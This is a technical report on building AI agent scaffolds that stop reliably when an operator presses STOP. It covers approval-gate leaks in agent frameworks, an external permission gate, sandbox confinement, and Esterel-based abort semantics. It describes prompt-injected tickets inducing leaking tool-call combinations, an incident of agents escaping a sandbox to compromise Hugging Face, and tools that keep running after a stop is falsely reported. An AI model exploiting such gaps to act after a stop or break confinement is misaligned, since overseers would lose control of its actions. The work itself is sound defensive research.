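The cancellation failures are the most relevant to STOP. Python can cancel a coroutine, a function that regularly hands back control, but it has no comparable way to interrupt an ordinary function on a worker thread. The caller is told that the run is over while the thread goes on to delete the messages. In JavaScript, where a program cannot interrupt a promise (the language's form of pending work), even fully asynchronous tools kept running. So whether a cancellation works can depend on how the tool is written. The OpenAI SDK sensibly rejects a timeout setting on any tool that it couldn't cancel.

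In *Stop Means Stop*, one independent researcher chose the clauses, wrote the tests and built the proposed repair. The yes-or-no results are easy to check because the probes are deterministic and need no model. The choice of clauses and the live experiments are more open to dispute.

### Why the pausing step leaks

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps. It starts every node that is ready, lets them all finish, and then works out which nodes are ready next. To find out where the leak begins and ends, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight nodes, each with one approval gate and up to three effects:

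| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same superstep | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on its own branch | 0 of 363 |

So the pause holds back everything that would start later, but the current superstep runs to its end. A weak abort similarly lets a block run one last time in the instant of the trigger. This analogy is this report's, not Khan's, and it is loose because execution can resume after an approval pause, and a superstep can take minutes while an instant should take almost no time.

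Still, the analogy helps explain the leak. The approval question comes from inside the step, as ASK did in the self-aborting block, so it can't trigger a strong abort in the same instant. STOP comes from outside, so a strong abort can keep the whole step from running, but only if STOP arrives before the step starts. If it arrives thirty seconds into a minute-long superstep, the superstep's effects may already have occurred.

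### Live models

A leak also requires the model to request the risky call and another call in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the calls this way in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate varied widely by task. GPT-4o did it in 75% of runs on a cleanup task but in none on a transfer task where Claude did it in 34%.

Khan then ran four models on the three tasks most likely to cause a leak, with a real LangGraph workflow executing the calls. In a second set of runs, every effect had to pass through an external gate:

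| Model | Effect ran during the pause | With the external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model produced the combination, the effect ran during the pause. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). The length of the pause made no difference, because the effect runs before anyone can answer.

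The 215 leaks show how often models produced a particular combination of calls in a workflow built to leak when they did. Khan makes a similar point, that the leak follows from the scheduler once a model has produced the combination, and that only the models' behaviour was in doubt. In the LangGraph workflow Khan describes, the approval question is on one branch and the risky effect is on the other. A developer would more naturally put the question on the risky call itself. In that case, going by the last row of the random-workflow results, the risky call waits and only its harmless neighbour runs. The leak does damage when the neighbour is also an effect and has no gate of its own.

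The combination never appeared in τ-bench, a benchmark Khan didn't write that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 replies with tool calls, and none of the 71 that contained a risky call also contained a read. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o put two or more writes into 9 of its 52 replies with risky calls, though Claude never did. On five tasks that called for two independent effects, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

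Khan also searched public issue trackers and found thirteen reports of related failures, but none described an action going ahead while an approval question was open. The sibling leak is therefore probably rare in ordinary use, but that is because models don't usually produce the dangerous combination, and the frameworks don't prevent it. An attacker can induce a model to produce it. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o produced the combination in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current agents, but the scheduler's behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

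### The barrier trichotomy

Could a framework simply fix this? Khan argues that it has to give something up, starting from two assumptions:

- **A1:** branches of one step can run at the same time, and each commits its effects independently.
- **A2:** an approval gate pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer the question until the step has returned control to the caller.

When a step has a gate on one branch and an effect on another, something must delay the effect until the gate's question is answered. Otherwise, the effect can leak by committing before the decision.

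If something does delay the effect, it is either the step's own schedule or something outside it. A schedule that delays one neighbouring effect must delay them all. The effects then queue behind the gate, and the step loses the parallelism in A1 for every branch that has an effect. Khan calls this serialisation. The other option, which Khan calls mediated admission, is a component outside the schedule that holds each effect and releases it only after a decision.

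The proof is little more than a careful division into cases, and Khan doesn't present it as an impossibility theorem, but it does show where a synchronous scaffold would fit. The tidier design for the ASK problem used mediated admission: the job emitted only requests, and a guard outside it turned them into orders. Khan's proposition allows the mediating component to be part of the framework, as long as the step's concurrent schedule doesn't control it.

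A stronger conventional engine faces the same choice. Temporal runs long business workflows and records the result of every completed activity, so it can reuse those results after a crash instead of repeating the work. In Khan's tests this did prevent repeated effects, but a neighbouring effect still ran while the workflow waited for approval. A blocking tool also finished its effect after a cancellation unless it sent heartbeats, the periodic signals through which Temporal delivers cancellation requests. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative.

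### An external gate

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs as a separate process beside the framework. Before each effect, a wrapper around the tool asks the gate for permission, and it performs the effect only if the gate replies "release". The request names the run and carries a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the effect, such as "delete message 4711". It also indicates whether the effect needs approval. The gate then goes through a fixed list:

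1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this key for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Cancellation takes precedence over any approval. A thread that survives cancellation may keep working, but the gate rejects its deletion requests. The agent is then interruptible in the first sense but not the second. If the gate is down, the wrappers reject requests too, which is inconvenient but safe.

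The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python and needs no change to the framework's source code. In twenty τ-bench episodes, the gate released all twenty legitimate writes and added about a millisecond to each.

Khan also checked the gate's logic with three tools. Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs, proved the safety properties for a model that handles one request at a time. TLC, which explores every state a model can reach, tried all orderings of requests, decisions and cancellations for up to four runs with three keys each, and found no violation in about 75 million states. TLAPS extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

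Those results concern a model of the gate. To connect the model to the real program, Khan ran both on 12 million random operations and found no difference. This is good evidence about the running code, but it isn't a proof. The checking uncovered two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which let the gate release the same effect twice.

The gate also falls short of what B4 requires, because B4 applies at the commit point and the gate acts earlier, at release. If the operator cancels a millisecond after the gate releases a deletion, but before the tool contacts the mail server, the message is still deleted after the stop, even though the gate worked as specified. Khan concedes that the gate cannot take back an effect it has already released.

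The gap hardly matters for a single deletion, but it could last minutes for a bulk delete that covers four hundred messages with one release. A scaffold could shrink it by requiring a separate release for each message. It could also wait to report "stopped" until every tool with a release has either finished or confirmed that it won't go ahead.

### Complete mediation

The gate can stop an effect only if the effect passes through it. Stopping an agent therefore requires complete mediation, which means that every effect passes through the program that enforces the stop. Khan takes the idea from reference monitors in computer security and cites a 1972 US Air Force study.

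With wrappers alone, the condition depends on the developer's memory. If somebody adds a calendar tool and forgets to wrap it, the tool goes straight past the gate, and nobody notices until a stop fails. Khan therefore uses features of the Linux operating system to confine the processes in which tools run:

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network namespace (a private network for a group of processes) | All traffic that leaves the private network, where the gate also runs | Files, local communication, shared memory |
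| eBPF hooks (small checks inside the kernel) | Network connections to any address except the gate's | Files, local communication, shared memory |
| seccomp filter (a list of permitted system calls) | Writing files, local sockets, shared memory | The provided connection to the gate |
| Landlock (file access rules) | Writing outside the tool's own folder | Reading files |

An unwrapped tool in a confined process fails with an error the first time it tries to act outside the process. If a developer mistakenly leaves a calendar tool unwrapped, the tool breaks instead of creating an unwanted appointment. In Khan's test of the last three channels (files, local sockets and shared memory), an unwrapped tool got through on all three without the filter and on none with it.

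A tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the mail server, even after a release, so in a real deployment some trusted component on the gate's side would have to do the sending and deleting. A synchronous scaffold could be that component.

### The argument in six premises

The six conditions for a reliable stop can now take a tighter form, ordered so that the later ones build on the earlier ones:

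1. Every effect of the agent passes through the synchronous program.
2. STOP wins in its own instant: when it is present, the program orders no effect, whatever other inputs arrive, and it orders none afterwards.
3. The program's reactions are fast, and they reach work that is already running outside it.
4. Premises 1 to 3 hold whatever text the model outputs.
5. The running code behaves as the language's semantics prescribes.
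6. Further training of the model doesn't make any of this false.

If all six hold, a stop order always works, meaning that the program starts no new effects and halts or blocks any that have not yet reached their commit point. A stop order cannot halt an effect that has already passed its commit point.

The exact meaning of Esterel's constructs supports premise 2. A strong abort with an immediate trigger satisfies that premise if it encloses the rest of the program and the programmer puts no effects in its handler. No Esterel construct can make premise 1 true, because premise 1 concerns everything outside the program.

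### Does every effect pass through the program?

Premise 1 can be met for an agent with a short list of fixed tools, such as the mailbox agent. If the scaffold alone has the password to the mail account, and the other processes have no network route to the mail server, a deletion has to go through the scaffold.

Even here, the scaffold has to handle calls to tools that don't exist. In Khan's experiments, Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs. Some scaffolds might pass an unknown name to a general-purpose handler, which would let the call run unchecked. A scaffold can prevent this by refusing unknown names.

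Generated code is harder to stop, because many agents can write and run a script in what the scaffold treats as one tool call. Suppose the owner approves "run cleanup.py" and the script deletes four hundred messages over its own connection. The scaffold has admitted only one effect, so STOP cannot act between deletions. Confinement helps a good deal, since a script without a connection or a password has to request each deletion through the scaffold.

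But coding agents often need the internet to download packages or read documentation, and they could cause effects through any address the developer allows. The problem is worse for an agent that operates a web browser, because its clicks all become web requests and the scaffold would have to work out which of them change something.

Confinement can also fail outright if a tool exploits a flaw in the operating system. Khan leaves out such tools, which is a normal limit for this kind of work but a significant one for capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards broke out of their sandbox during an internal test of hacking ability and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Premise 1 therefore depends on the agent being unable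 to break its confinement, which developers have less reason to assume as models improve.

Jobs that the agent has started elsewhere can keep running after a stop, even when the confinement works perfectly. Suppose the agent creates a mail filter that deletes every future message from a certain sender. Creating the filter is an effect, and the scaffold admits it properly. When the operator presses STOP an hour later, the scaffold starts no further effects, but the mail provider keeps deleting messages. Scheduled messages, cloud jobs and subagents on other machines raise the same problem. Perez warns in general terms that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues list ending subagents and background tasks, and withdrawing credentials, among the open questions about retiring an agent.

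On a strict reading, the filter satisfies premise 1 because its creation passed through the program, but it still removes messages after STOP, and the owner is unlikely to care about that distinction. A scaffold could treat any call that starts a lasting job as a special kind of effect that always needs approval, and record a way to cancel each one. STOP would then have to trigger those cancellations, which are themselves effects. The rule that nothing happens after STOP would need an exception for them, and the programmer would have to write it narrowly enough that the agent couldn't use it for anything else.

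## Running model calls and tools under a synchronous program

In the four-message job, `emit M3` counted as sending the third message. A real mail tool needs perhaps half a second to send one, so it has to run outside the synchronous program, as model calls do. If the scaffold called the model like an ordinary function and the call took twenty seconds, a STOP that arrived after one second would wait another nineteen, because the program can't read new inputs until it finishes its current reaction.

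### External tasks

Esterel has a statement for slow work, `exec`:

```
exec MODEL (reply) (history) return REPLY
```

This statement starts a task named MODEL outside the program and passes it the value of `history`. The branch containing the statement then waits while all other branches keep reacting. In some later instant, the environment sends the return signal REPLY, the program stores the result in `reply`, and the branch continues. Berry intended the statement for long computations and for physical actions, such as a robot grasping an object. A return signal is an input that the program can't emit. Every `exec` needs its own return signal, so that the signal identifies which task has finished.

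In *Communicating Reactive Processes*, Berry, Ramesh and Shyamasundar (1993) break `exec` into a start signal to the environment, a return signal from it, and a kill signal that goes out if an abort or a trap ends the statement early. A programmer could easily write the start and the return by hand, as `emit START; await REPLY`. The kill signal is harder because an abort anywhere further out in the program may trigger it, so they made `exec` a primitive. A scaffold would not need to keep a list of running tools, since one abort around the whole program sends a kill signal to every task inside it.

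For each task, the programmer writes four functions that connect these signals to the outside world. Berry (2018), in *Esterel de A à Z*, a lecture series in Paris, calls this interface precise but rather heavy to use. For the mailbox agent, the functions might do the following:

| Function | Model call | Delete tool |
|---|---|---|
| start | Send the request to the model's provider | Launch the tool's process |
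| kill | Ask the provider to cancel | End the process |
| suspend | Hold back the reply if it arrives | Freeze the process |
| resume | Deliver the held reply | Let the process continue |

If STOP arrives before the return signal, strong and weak aborts both send the task a kill signal and leave the result variable unchanged. If both signals arrive in the same instant, a weak abort stores the result but a strong abort doesn't. The strong abort also sends no kill signal, because the task is already over. So after a strong abort, the task may have deleted a message without leaving any trace in the program's variables. Berry's fix is to test for the return signal in the abort's handler, where a scaffold could log the deletion.

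A task can also start and end in the same instant. Suppose a programmer uses a weak abort by mistake, and the owner's approval arrives together with STOP. The block runs one last time and reaches the statement that deletes the message. A plain `emit` would send the delete order, but under the rules of Berry and colleagues, an `exec` would send neither a start signal nor a kill signal, so the tool would never run. A scaffold that performs its effects as external tasks is therefore partly protected against this mistake.

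Suppose the owner corrects the instruction while the model is still answering the old one. The scaffold kills the call and starts another in the same instant. Both may run briefly because the provider needs time to cancel the first. If the old reply arrives late, the program must not treat it as the new one. The v5 interface therefore gives every run of a task its own number, so the code around the program can discard an outdated reply. A scaffold should generate these numbers itself. Joshi lists cases in which a model sends blank or duplicate call numbers, or a retried reply reuses the numbers of the abandoned one.

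### Delivering the inputs

Ordinary code has to collect the clicks, replies and tool results and pass them to the synchronous program. For ABRO compiled to C, this code calls one function to mark A as present, another for B, and then a third to compute the reaction. Berry doesn't specify when or how often the code should do this, but strictly requires that the reaction be atomic and that the input values stay constant until it ends.

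The surrounding code has to buffer any input that arrives during a reaction and deliver it in the next one. If STOP could change from absent to present partway through a reaction, the outer abort might read it as absent and run its body while another branch read it as present. The proof that a program has at most one reaction to given inputs would then no longer apply.

The code that starts reactions also has to start one when STOP arrives. If it started one only when a model or a tool returned, STOP could sit in the buffer for twenty seconds even if the Esterel program were correct. Proofs about the Esterel program don't cover this mistake, so the code that starts reactions needs separate tests.

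### Web requests in HipHop

HipHop has used this arrangement for web services since 2013. Its music player, which has a single weak abort around five components, also fetches a picture of the current artist. It requests one from two websites at once and uses the first to arrive, and a trap then aborts the other request. If the artist changes before either site responds, an outer loop aborts both requests and starts new ones. The stop button is outermost in this nesting, which Berry and Serrano sum up as "external preemptions dominate internal ones".

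An agent could use the same pattern to ask two models a question and keep the first answer. Esterel also has a built-in form of `exec` for such races, which starts several tasks together, accepts the first to return and kills the rest. This is fine for model calls and searches but a bad idea for tasks with side effects, since a losing task may already have sent an email.

*HipHop.js* (Berry and Serrano, 2020) brought the language to JavaScript. Its compiler turns a program into plain sequential JavaScript that runs in an unmodified browser or server. Berry's 2018 lecture has a small example that resembles an agent's chain of calls. The user types a French sentence, and the program sends it to a service for translation into English and Spanish. As each version arrives, the program sends it back for translation into French. A new sentence restarts all four translations, so an English version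 of the old sentence can't trigger a translation back into French.

Many agent scaffolds are written in JavaScript, so HipHop.js is probably the easiest way to try a synchronous scaffold today. But HipHop.js handles remote calls as promises, which JavaScript can't interrupt. An abort can make the program ignore the answer, but the request continues unless the programmer supplies a way to cancel it.

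### The mailbox scaffold

Here is the core of a mailbox scaffold in Esterel, without declarations and with deletion as its only effect:

```
abort
  loop                                     % the planner
    exec MODEL (reply) (history) return REPLY;
    emit PROPOSE(target(reply));           % a request, no effect
    await RESULT;
    history := extend(history, reply, ?RESULT)
  end loop
||
  loop                                     % the output stage
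    await PROPOSE;
    await [ALLOW or DENY];
    present DENY then
      emit RESULT("refused")
    else
      exec DELETE (outcome) (?PROPOSE) return DONE;
      emit RESULT(outcome)
    end present
  end loop
when immediate STOP do
  emit STOPPING;
  await QUIET;
  emit STOPPED
end abort
```

The planner calls the model, turns its reply into a proposal and waits for the result. It can't delete anything itself, because the only statement that starts the delete tool is in the output stage. The output stage waits for a proposal and then for the owner's decision. If ALLOW and DENY arrive together, DENY takes priority. A fuller version would run the list and read tools in the planner, and end the job when a reply contains no tool calls. ALLOW should also carry the number of the proposal it answers, so that a late click on an old proposal can't approve a new one.

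The strong abort with an immediate trigger encloses both branches. Its handler contains no effects. The handler emits STOPPING, which the interface can show at once, then waits for QUIET, an input that the code around the tools sends when no tool is running. It reports that the agent has stopped only after it receives QUIET.

The program therefore meets the conditions for premise 2. The owner has to start a new job to make the agent act again.

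### When STOP arrives

Suppose the agent goes through one round of this loop with the following timings, all of them invented:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The scaffold starts the model call |
| 8.0 s | The reply arrives and proposes deleting message 4711 |
| 11.0 s | The owner's approval arrives and the delete tool starts |
| 11.2 s | The tool hands the request to the mail server (commit point) |
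| 11.6 s | The server confirms the deletion |

A press of the Stop button takes 0.1 seconds to reach the scaffold, which then reacts in about a millisecond. What the owner gets depends on when the press comes:

| Case | Button pressed | STOP read | State of the job | Does the message survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4.0 s | 4.1 s | The model is generating | Yes |
| (b) | 9.5 s | 9.6 s | The proposal is waiting for approval | Yes |
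| (c) | 11.05 s | 11.15 s | The tool is preparing its request | Only if the kill works within 0.05 s |
| (d) | 11.2 s | 11.3 s | The server has the request | No |

In all four cases the program starts no further effects.

In case (a), the scaffold asks the provider to cancel the call. The provider may keep generating text and charging for it, but the reply can no longer lead to a deletion because the planner that would have read it is gone. The kill function should send an explicit cancellation, because closing the connection may not stop the generation. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of overloaded model servers, describes advice to let a generation continue after its client disconnects, in case the client returns, and to cancel only through a separate request when the user asks to stop. It also tests a proxy that waits ten seconds after the last client disconnects before cancelling.

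In case (b), the abort ends the wait for approval, so a click on "Allow" that arrives with STOP or after it has no effect.

Case (c) is the difficult one because the abort has ended the `exec` statement while the tool is still running outside the program. If the tool is a process on the same machine, the operating system can normally end it within the remaining 0.05 seconds. If it runs on a server 0.1 seconds away, the kill signal arrives after the commit point. The semantics guarantees that the program sends the signal, but not that it has any effect.

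In case (d), it is too late to stop the deletion. The scaffold can only record that it went through, so that the owner knows to look in the trash.

With these timings, the tool spends 0.2 of 11.6 seconds between its start and its commit point, so a STOP at a random moment would land there less than 2% of the time. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with *Airlock*, a runtime that contains faults in multi-agent systems. Across seven test workflows with a late alarm, 76 harmful effects were still preventable when the alarm came, and the agents had already issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that had not run yet, which an abort prevents outright. As with Khan's gate, a bulk deletion would leave a much longer gap.

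### Shrinking the gap

The scaffold can make case (c) rarer by splitting the delete tool in two:

```
exec PREPARE (ticket) (?PROPOSE) return READY;
exec COMMIT (outcome) (ticket) return DONE
```

PREPARE finds the message and opens the connection without changing the mailbox, and COMMIT only hands over the request. If STOP arrives during PREPARE, or in the same instant as READY, COMMIT never starts. This shortens the period in which a kill can race the request from 0.2 seconds to the time COMMIT takes to reach the server.

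Airlock's gateway checks every registered effect again just before it commits, under a lock that stop commands also need. If a stop command gets the lock first, the gateway refuses the effect. If the effect gets the lock first, it counts as committed, and the gateway records it before calling the device. In a smart-home test with a late alarm, 13 faulty lamp commands per run went through without containment and none with it.

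Both designs need tools that can prepare an action without committing it. A mail tool usually can, but if the scaffold needs to interrupt a shell command or a script that someone else wrote, it can only kill the process.

### How current runtimes treat a running tool

Several recent agent runtimes divide a stop into similar phases. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for coding agents that handles interruptions after the model's reply, before each tool, during a tool and before the next model call. The main agent and its subagents share an abort controller, so one signal reaches all of them, much like a broadcast STOP. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) separates the model's proposals from authorised execution, as the mailbox scaffold does. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager assigns tasks to computer-operating agents and can cancel running tasks.

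| Runtime | Stop before a tool starts | Stop while a tool is running |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi's harness | No tool starts | A shell command ran to its end in one mode |
| Wang and colleagues | The engine skips the tool and records a cancellation | The engine distinguishes a stop from a refusal |
| Jin and colleagues | The call ends as cancelled | Tools that support cancellation receive it |
| *Multi-Agent Computer Use* | The manager can cancel only running tasks | The runtime kills the process |
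| Zhan and colleagues | The runtime can hold the task or revoke its permission | The gateway checks again before the commit |

Most of these designs can reliably keep a tool from starting, but they differ mainly in how they handle one that is already running. In Joshi's tests, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", which the user would have believed, but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three runs. The mailbox scaffold waits for QUIET to prevent this kind of false report.

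A synchronous scaffold has an advantage before a tool starts, because one outer abort replaces the separate checks that Wang and colleagues place at four points. It would be no better at stopping a running tool that ignores its kill signal.

A stop can also cover too little of a job. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, tasks that depend on a cancelled task go ahead as if it had finished, unless the manager changes the plan. This is sensible when the manager wants to drop one of several searches, but it would be dangerous in an emergency stop, since cancelling "check which invitations are real" could start "decline the invitations". In a synchronous program, an abort around the whole job ends both tasks.

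The message the model receives after a stop matters if the owner later continues the job. When a call is denied or cancelled, Agentao instructs the model not to retry the denied action by other means. Joshi treats that wording as a fault when the call was stopped, because nobody refused the action. The model might then avoid a step that the owner was happy with.

### Cleaning up

An abort can leave the system in a bad state even if every tool stops when told to. In an example from Berry's lecture, a block switches on the motor that closes a lift door and waits until the door is shut. If a passenger breaks the light beam, an abort ends the block, but the motor keeps running because nothing has switched it off. Esterel v7 solves this with `finalize`, which attaches clean-up code to a block and runs it however the block ends. Here the clean-up code switches off the motor.

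Sant'Anna, Ierusalimschy and colleagues describe Céu, a descendant of Esterel for small devices, in *The Design and Implementation of the Synchronous Language CÉU*. The Céu compiler rejects certain calls to outside code unless the programmer attaches clean-up code. In one example, a program passes a message to a radio and waits for an acknowledgement. If an abort ends the wait, the clean-up code cancels the transmission. The compiler can check whether the clean-up code exists, but Sant'Anna and colleagues note that it can't check whether the code does the right thing.

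A scaffold could use `finalize` to release a lock on the mailbox or close a connection. But clean-up code runs in the instant of STOP despite the strong abort, so programmers must not put effects in it, just as they must not put them in the abort's handler.

Clean-up code also can't finish or undo a partly completed action. Suppose the owner approves the deletion of 400 messages as one call and STOP kills the tool after 150. The mailbox is now in a state that neither the owner nor the model planned. Ada, a general-purpose language with a built-in abort, partly addresses this by letting a program mark operations during which an abort has to wait. A delete tool could mark each deletion this way and stop between two of them. According to the Ada Reference Manual's *D.6. Preemptive Abort*, on a single processor the abort completes at the first point outside a marked operation. On a multiprocessor,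 the manual allows longer delays if the implementation documents their causes.

Repairing the damage requires knowing what happened. Joshi's rule is to log every call with side effects before the tool starts and every result before the interface shows it. If the log contains a start without a result, the scaffold reports the outcome as unknown and tells the model to check before repeating the call. For the bulk deletion, the model would compare the mailbox with the list of 400.

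The scaffold can compensate for the 150 deletions by restoring the messages from the trash. For an unwanted email, the best compensation may be another email apologising for it. In both cases, as with the cancelled flight, the repair should be a new job that the owner starts.

### Resuming after a pause

If a return signal arrives while a pause has frozen its `exec`, the program loses the signal, just as it would lose a click on "Allow". The owner can click again, but the planner will wait forever for a reply the model has already sent. Berry makes the environment responsible for repeating the signal until the block is active again, which is why the suspend function in the table above holds the reply back.

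A paused program's information goes out of date even when no signal is lost. Suppose the model proposes deleting "the third message in the list", the owner pauses the agent, and two new messages arrive during the pause. The program resumes from exactly the same state, as the semantics guarantees, but the third message is now a different one.

Stable message numbers prevent this mistake, but the owner may have replied to message 4711 during the pause and now want to keep it. After a long pause, it is safer for the agent to drop any open proposal and read the mailbox again. In Esterel, the Resume button would trigger a strong abort around the planner and the output stage, and both would then restart, which requires another model call.

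### How long STOP takes to act

Esterel and Céu reject loops that could run forever within an instant, so every reaction ends if the ordinary functions it calls end. Worst-case reaction analysis looks for the slowest path the program can take through an instant and estimates how long that path takes on a given processor.

Let *r* be that worst case. The delay between the arrival of STOP and the end of the reaction that handles it then depends on how the program receives its inputs:

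| How instants start | Longest delay | Example with *r* = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals of length *p*, with *p* at least *r* | *p* + *r* | 11 ms if *p* = 10 ms |
| As soon as inputs are waiting, which all go into one instant | 2*r* | 2 ms |
| One event per instant, with *k* events already in the queue | (*k* + 2)*r* | 502 ms if *k* = 500 |

The 2*r* comes from a STOP that arrives just after one reaction has started and must wait for it to end before its own reaction can begin. The last row describes Céu, which handles events one at a time in order of arrival. A queue of 500 events is plausible if the model streams its reply and every fragment of text counts as an event. The surrounding code could avoid the wait by moving STOP to the front of the queue.

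The choice also affects what happens when an approval and STOP arrive close together. If the approval is ahead of STOP in Céu's queue, the program handles it first and starts the deletion, which STOP then has to kill. An Esterel program that reads both in one instant never starts the deletion. Sant'Anna and colleagues object that real events are never exactly simultaneous, and that the implementation determines whether two of them share a tick. They are right that an Esterel scaffold favours STOP only when the surrounding code happens to deliver both signals together. That still seems the better default for a stop button, because the owner who presses it would rather lose an approval than a message.

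If two clicks on "Allow" arrive between ticks and go into the same instant, Esterel treats them as one. Two presses of Stop can safely merge, but approvals for different messages need separate signals or a way to combine their values.

A stop order typed as text can also wait in a queue, as may have happened in Yue's case. Sema Code's engine merges consecutive queued messages into a single prompt, so the model might receive "stop" together with earlier messages. The abort controller avoids this if the stop button is connected to it.

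For the mailbox scaffold, *r* should be tiny, but two problems that the language can't detect can make it larger. First, the functions `target` and `extend` are ordinary code that runs inside the reaction. If `extend` copies a conversation of several hundred pages, or if somebody makes it summarise the conversation with another model call, the reaction becomes slow and STOP has to wait. Second, on an ordinary computer, the operating system can interrupt the scaffold at any time, so *r* can be measured there but not proven to stay within a bound.

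In practice, the slowest step is probably getting the stop command from the button to the scaffold. Zhan and colleagues planned for stop commands to take effect within 400 milliseconds, because in pilot runs 99% of them had taken less than 330 milliseconds at every site. In the main experiments, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds. With that delay, the owner in the timeline would have to press Stop before the delete tool started.

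So a scaffold on one machine can easily meet the first half of premise 3, that the program reacts quickly. The second half, that its reactions reach work already running outside the program, has to be checked for every tool. A tool doesn't meet it if it can neither be killed quickly nor wait for a final permission.

If the owner's phone loses its connection, STOP never arrives at all. Because an Esterel program can react to the absence of a signal, the scaffold can treat silence as a stop order. The phone sends ALIVE every second, and this loop runs beside the main abort:

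```
loop
  await 5 SECOND;
  emit LOST
each ALIVE
```

Every ALIVE restarts the count, so the loop emits LOST only after five seconds without one. The main abort then triggers on `immediate [STOP or LOST]`. LOST doesn't cause the kind of paradox that ASK did, because it comes from outside the block it ends. Airlock's leases, which are time limits on a task's authority, are similar. The drawback is that the agent also stops when the owner loses their connection for five seconds, for example in a train tunnel.

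## Determinism when one component is a language model

A model can return different text on different runs, even given the same mailbox and instruction. Under premise 4, the scaffold must stop the agent whatever that text is. Synchronous languages meet most of this requirement because of how they define determinism.

### Determinism relative to inputs

A program is deterministic in Berry's sense if the same sequence of inputs always gives the same outputs, even when the inputs are unpredictable. ABRO is deterministic even if dice rolls decide the inputs A, B and R, because anyone who writes down the rolls can work out every output.

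In the mailbox scaffold, REPLY is an input signal whose value is the model's text. If the model proposes deleting message 4711 on Monday and message 4712 on Tuesday, the scaffold has received two different input sequences, so its outputs may differ too. Randomness in the model therefore doesn't make the scaffold nondeterministic. Berry and Serrano treat web services the same way in HipHop, where the only remaining nondeterminism comes from the environment.

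Whether a system counts as deterministic depends on where one draws the line between program and environment. Berry's example is the Unix kernel, which may be deterministic inside but looks nondeterministic to a user who can't see what other users are doing. The owner of a mailbox agent sees the scaffold and the model as one system, and that system is unpredictable, so calling it a "deterministic agent" would be misleading.

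### The stop property as a formula

Let *i* be a sequence of inputs, where *i*(*t*) contains the signals present in instant *t* and their values. It covers everything that reaches the scaffold, including the model's replies, the owner's clicks and the mail server's answers. Because the scaffold is deterministic, its outputs are a function of *i*, and F(*i*)(*t*) stands for the outputs in instant *t*. Let E be the set of outputs that order an effect, such as the start signal for the delete tool. Kill signals and messages to the owner are not in E. For a single job, the stop property is:

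```
for all i, s and t with s ≤ t:
  if STOP is in i(s), then F(i)(t) contains nothing from E
```

The case *s* = *t* covers the instant of STOP, and the other cases cover the rest of the job. The mailbox scaffold has this property because it meets the conditions for premise 2.

The formula contains no probabilities and doesn't need any. Let V be the set of input sequences on which a scaffold orders an effect after STOP, and let μ be the probability distribution over input sequences that the model, the owner and the mail server jointly produce. The probability of a violation is then μ(V). If the formula holds, V is empty, so μ(V) = 0 for every μ. This result therefore doesn't depend on the model's size, its temperature setting or any instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. It holds even if the model chooses its replies in response to what the scaffold did earlier, since those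 replies still form part of some input sequence.

If V is not empty, how often the scaffold fails depends on the model. Suppose a scaffold passes calls to unknown tools to a general handler outside the abort. V then contains sequences in which the model invents a tool name after STOP. This bug would occur often with Llama, which frequently made up tool names in Khan's tests, but rarely with a model that hardly ever does.

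Testing can't show that V is empty. Khan's 1,200 live runs with the external gate produced no leaks, but if they are treated as a random sample, the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.25% (at 95% confidence). A proof over all input sequences would not have this sampling uncertainty.

The formula covers every possible text only if the scaffold can also handle every possible text. `target(reply)` must return a value for any string, even if that value is only "no valid target". If it crashes or runs forever on a strange reply, the reaction never ends and the program never reads STOP. The code around the program should limit reply length to keep reactions fast. The model's text should also enter the program only as the value of REPLY. If the surrounding code searched replies for the phrase "the owner agrees" and set ALLOW when it found it, the model could approve its own deletions.

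With these precautions, premise 4 holds for the scaffold's own reactions. The model's text could still cause effects elsewhere, for instance through a script with its own connection, unless the confinement required by premise 1 prevents it.

### Probabilities and eventual outcomes

This argument works only for properties that hold on every input sequence. "The agent deletes a wrong message in fewer than 1% of runs" isn't one of them. Some sequences contain a wrong proposal and a careless approval, and how often they occur depends on μ.

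Properties about what eventually happens have a similar problem. "Every approved deletion eventually succeeds" is false on the sequence in which the mail server never answers. The mailbox scaffold's own report is also affected, because the scaffold emits STOPPED after QUIET arrives, and QUIET may never arrive if a tool hangs. The scaffold therefore guarantees that it orders no effects after STOP, but not that the owner will ever see the word "stopped".

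The handler can fix this with a time limit, by waiting for either QUIET or five occurrences of SECOND and reporting "stop unconfirmed" if the fifth SECOND comes first. The owner then gets an answer by the fifth SECOND on every input sequence, although something still has to ensure that SECOND keeps arriving.

### Harm before the stop
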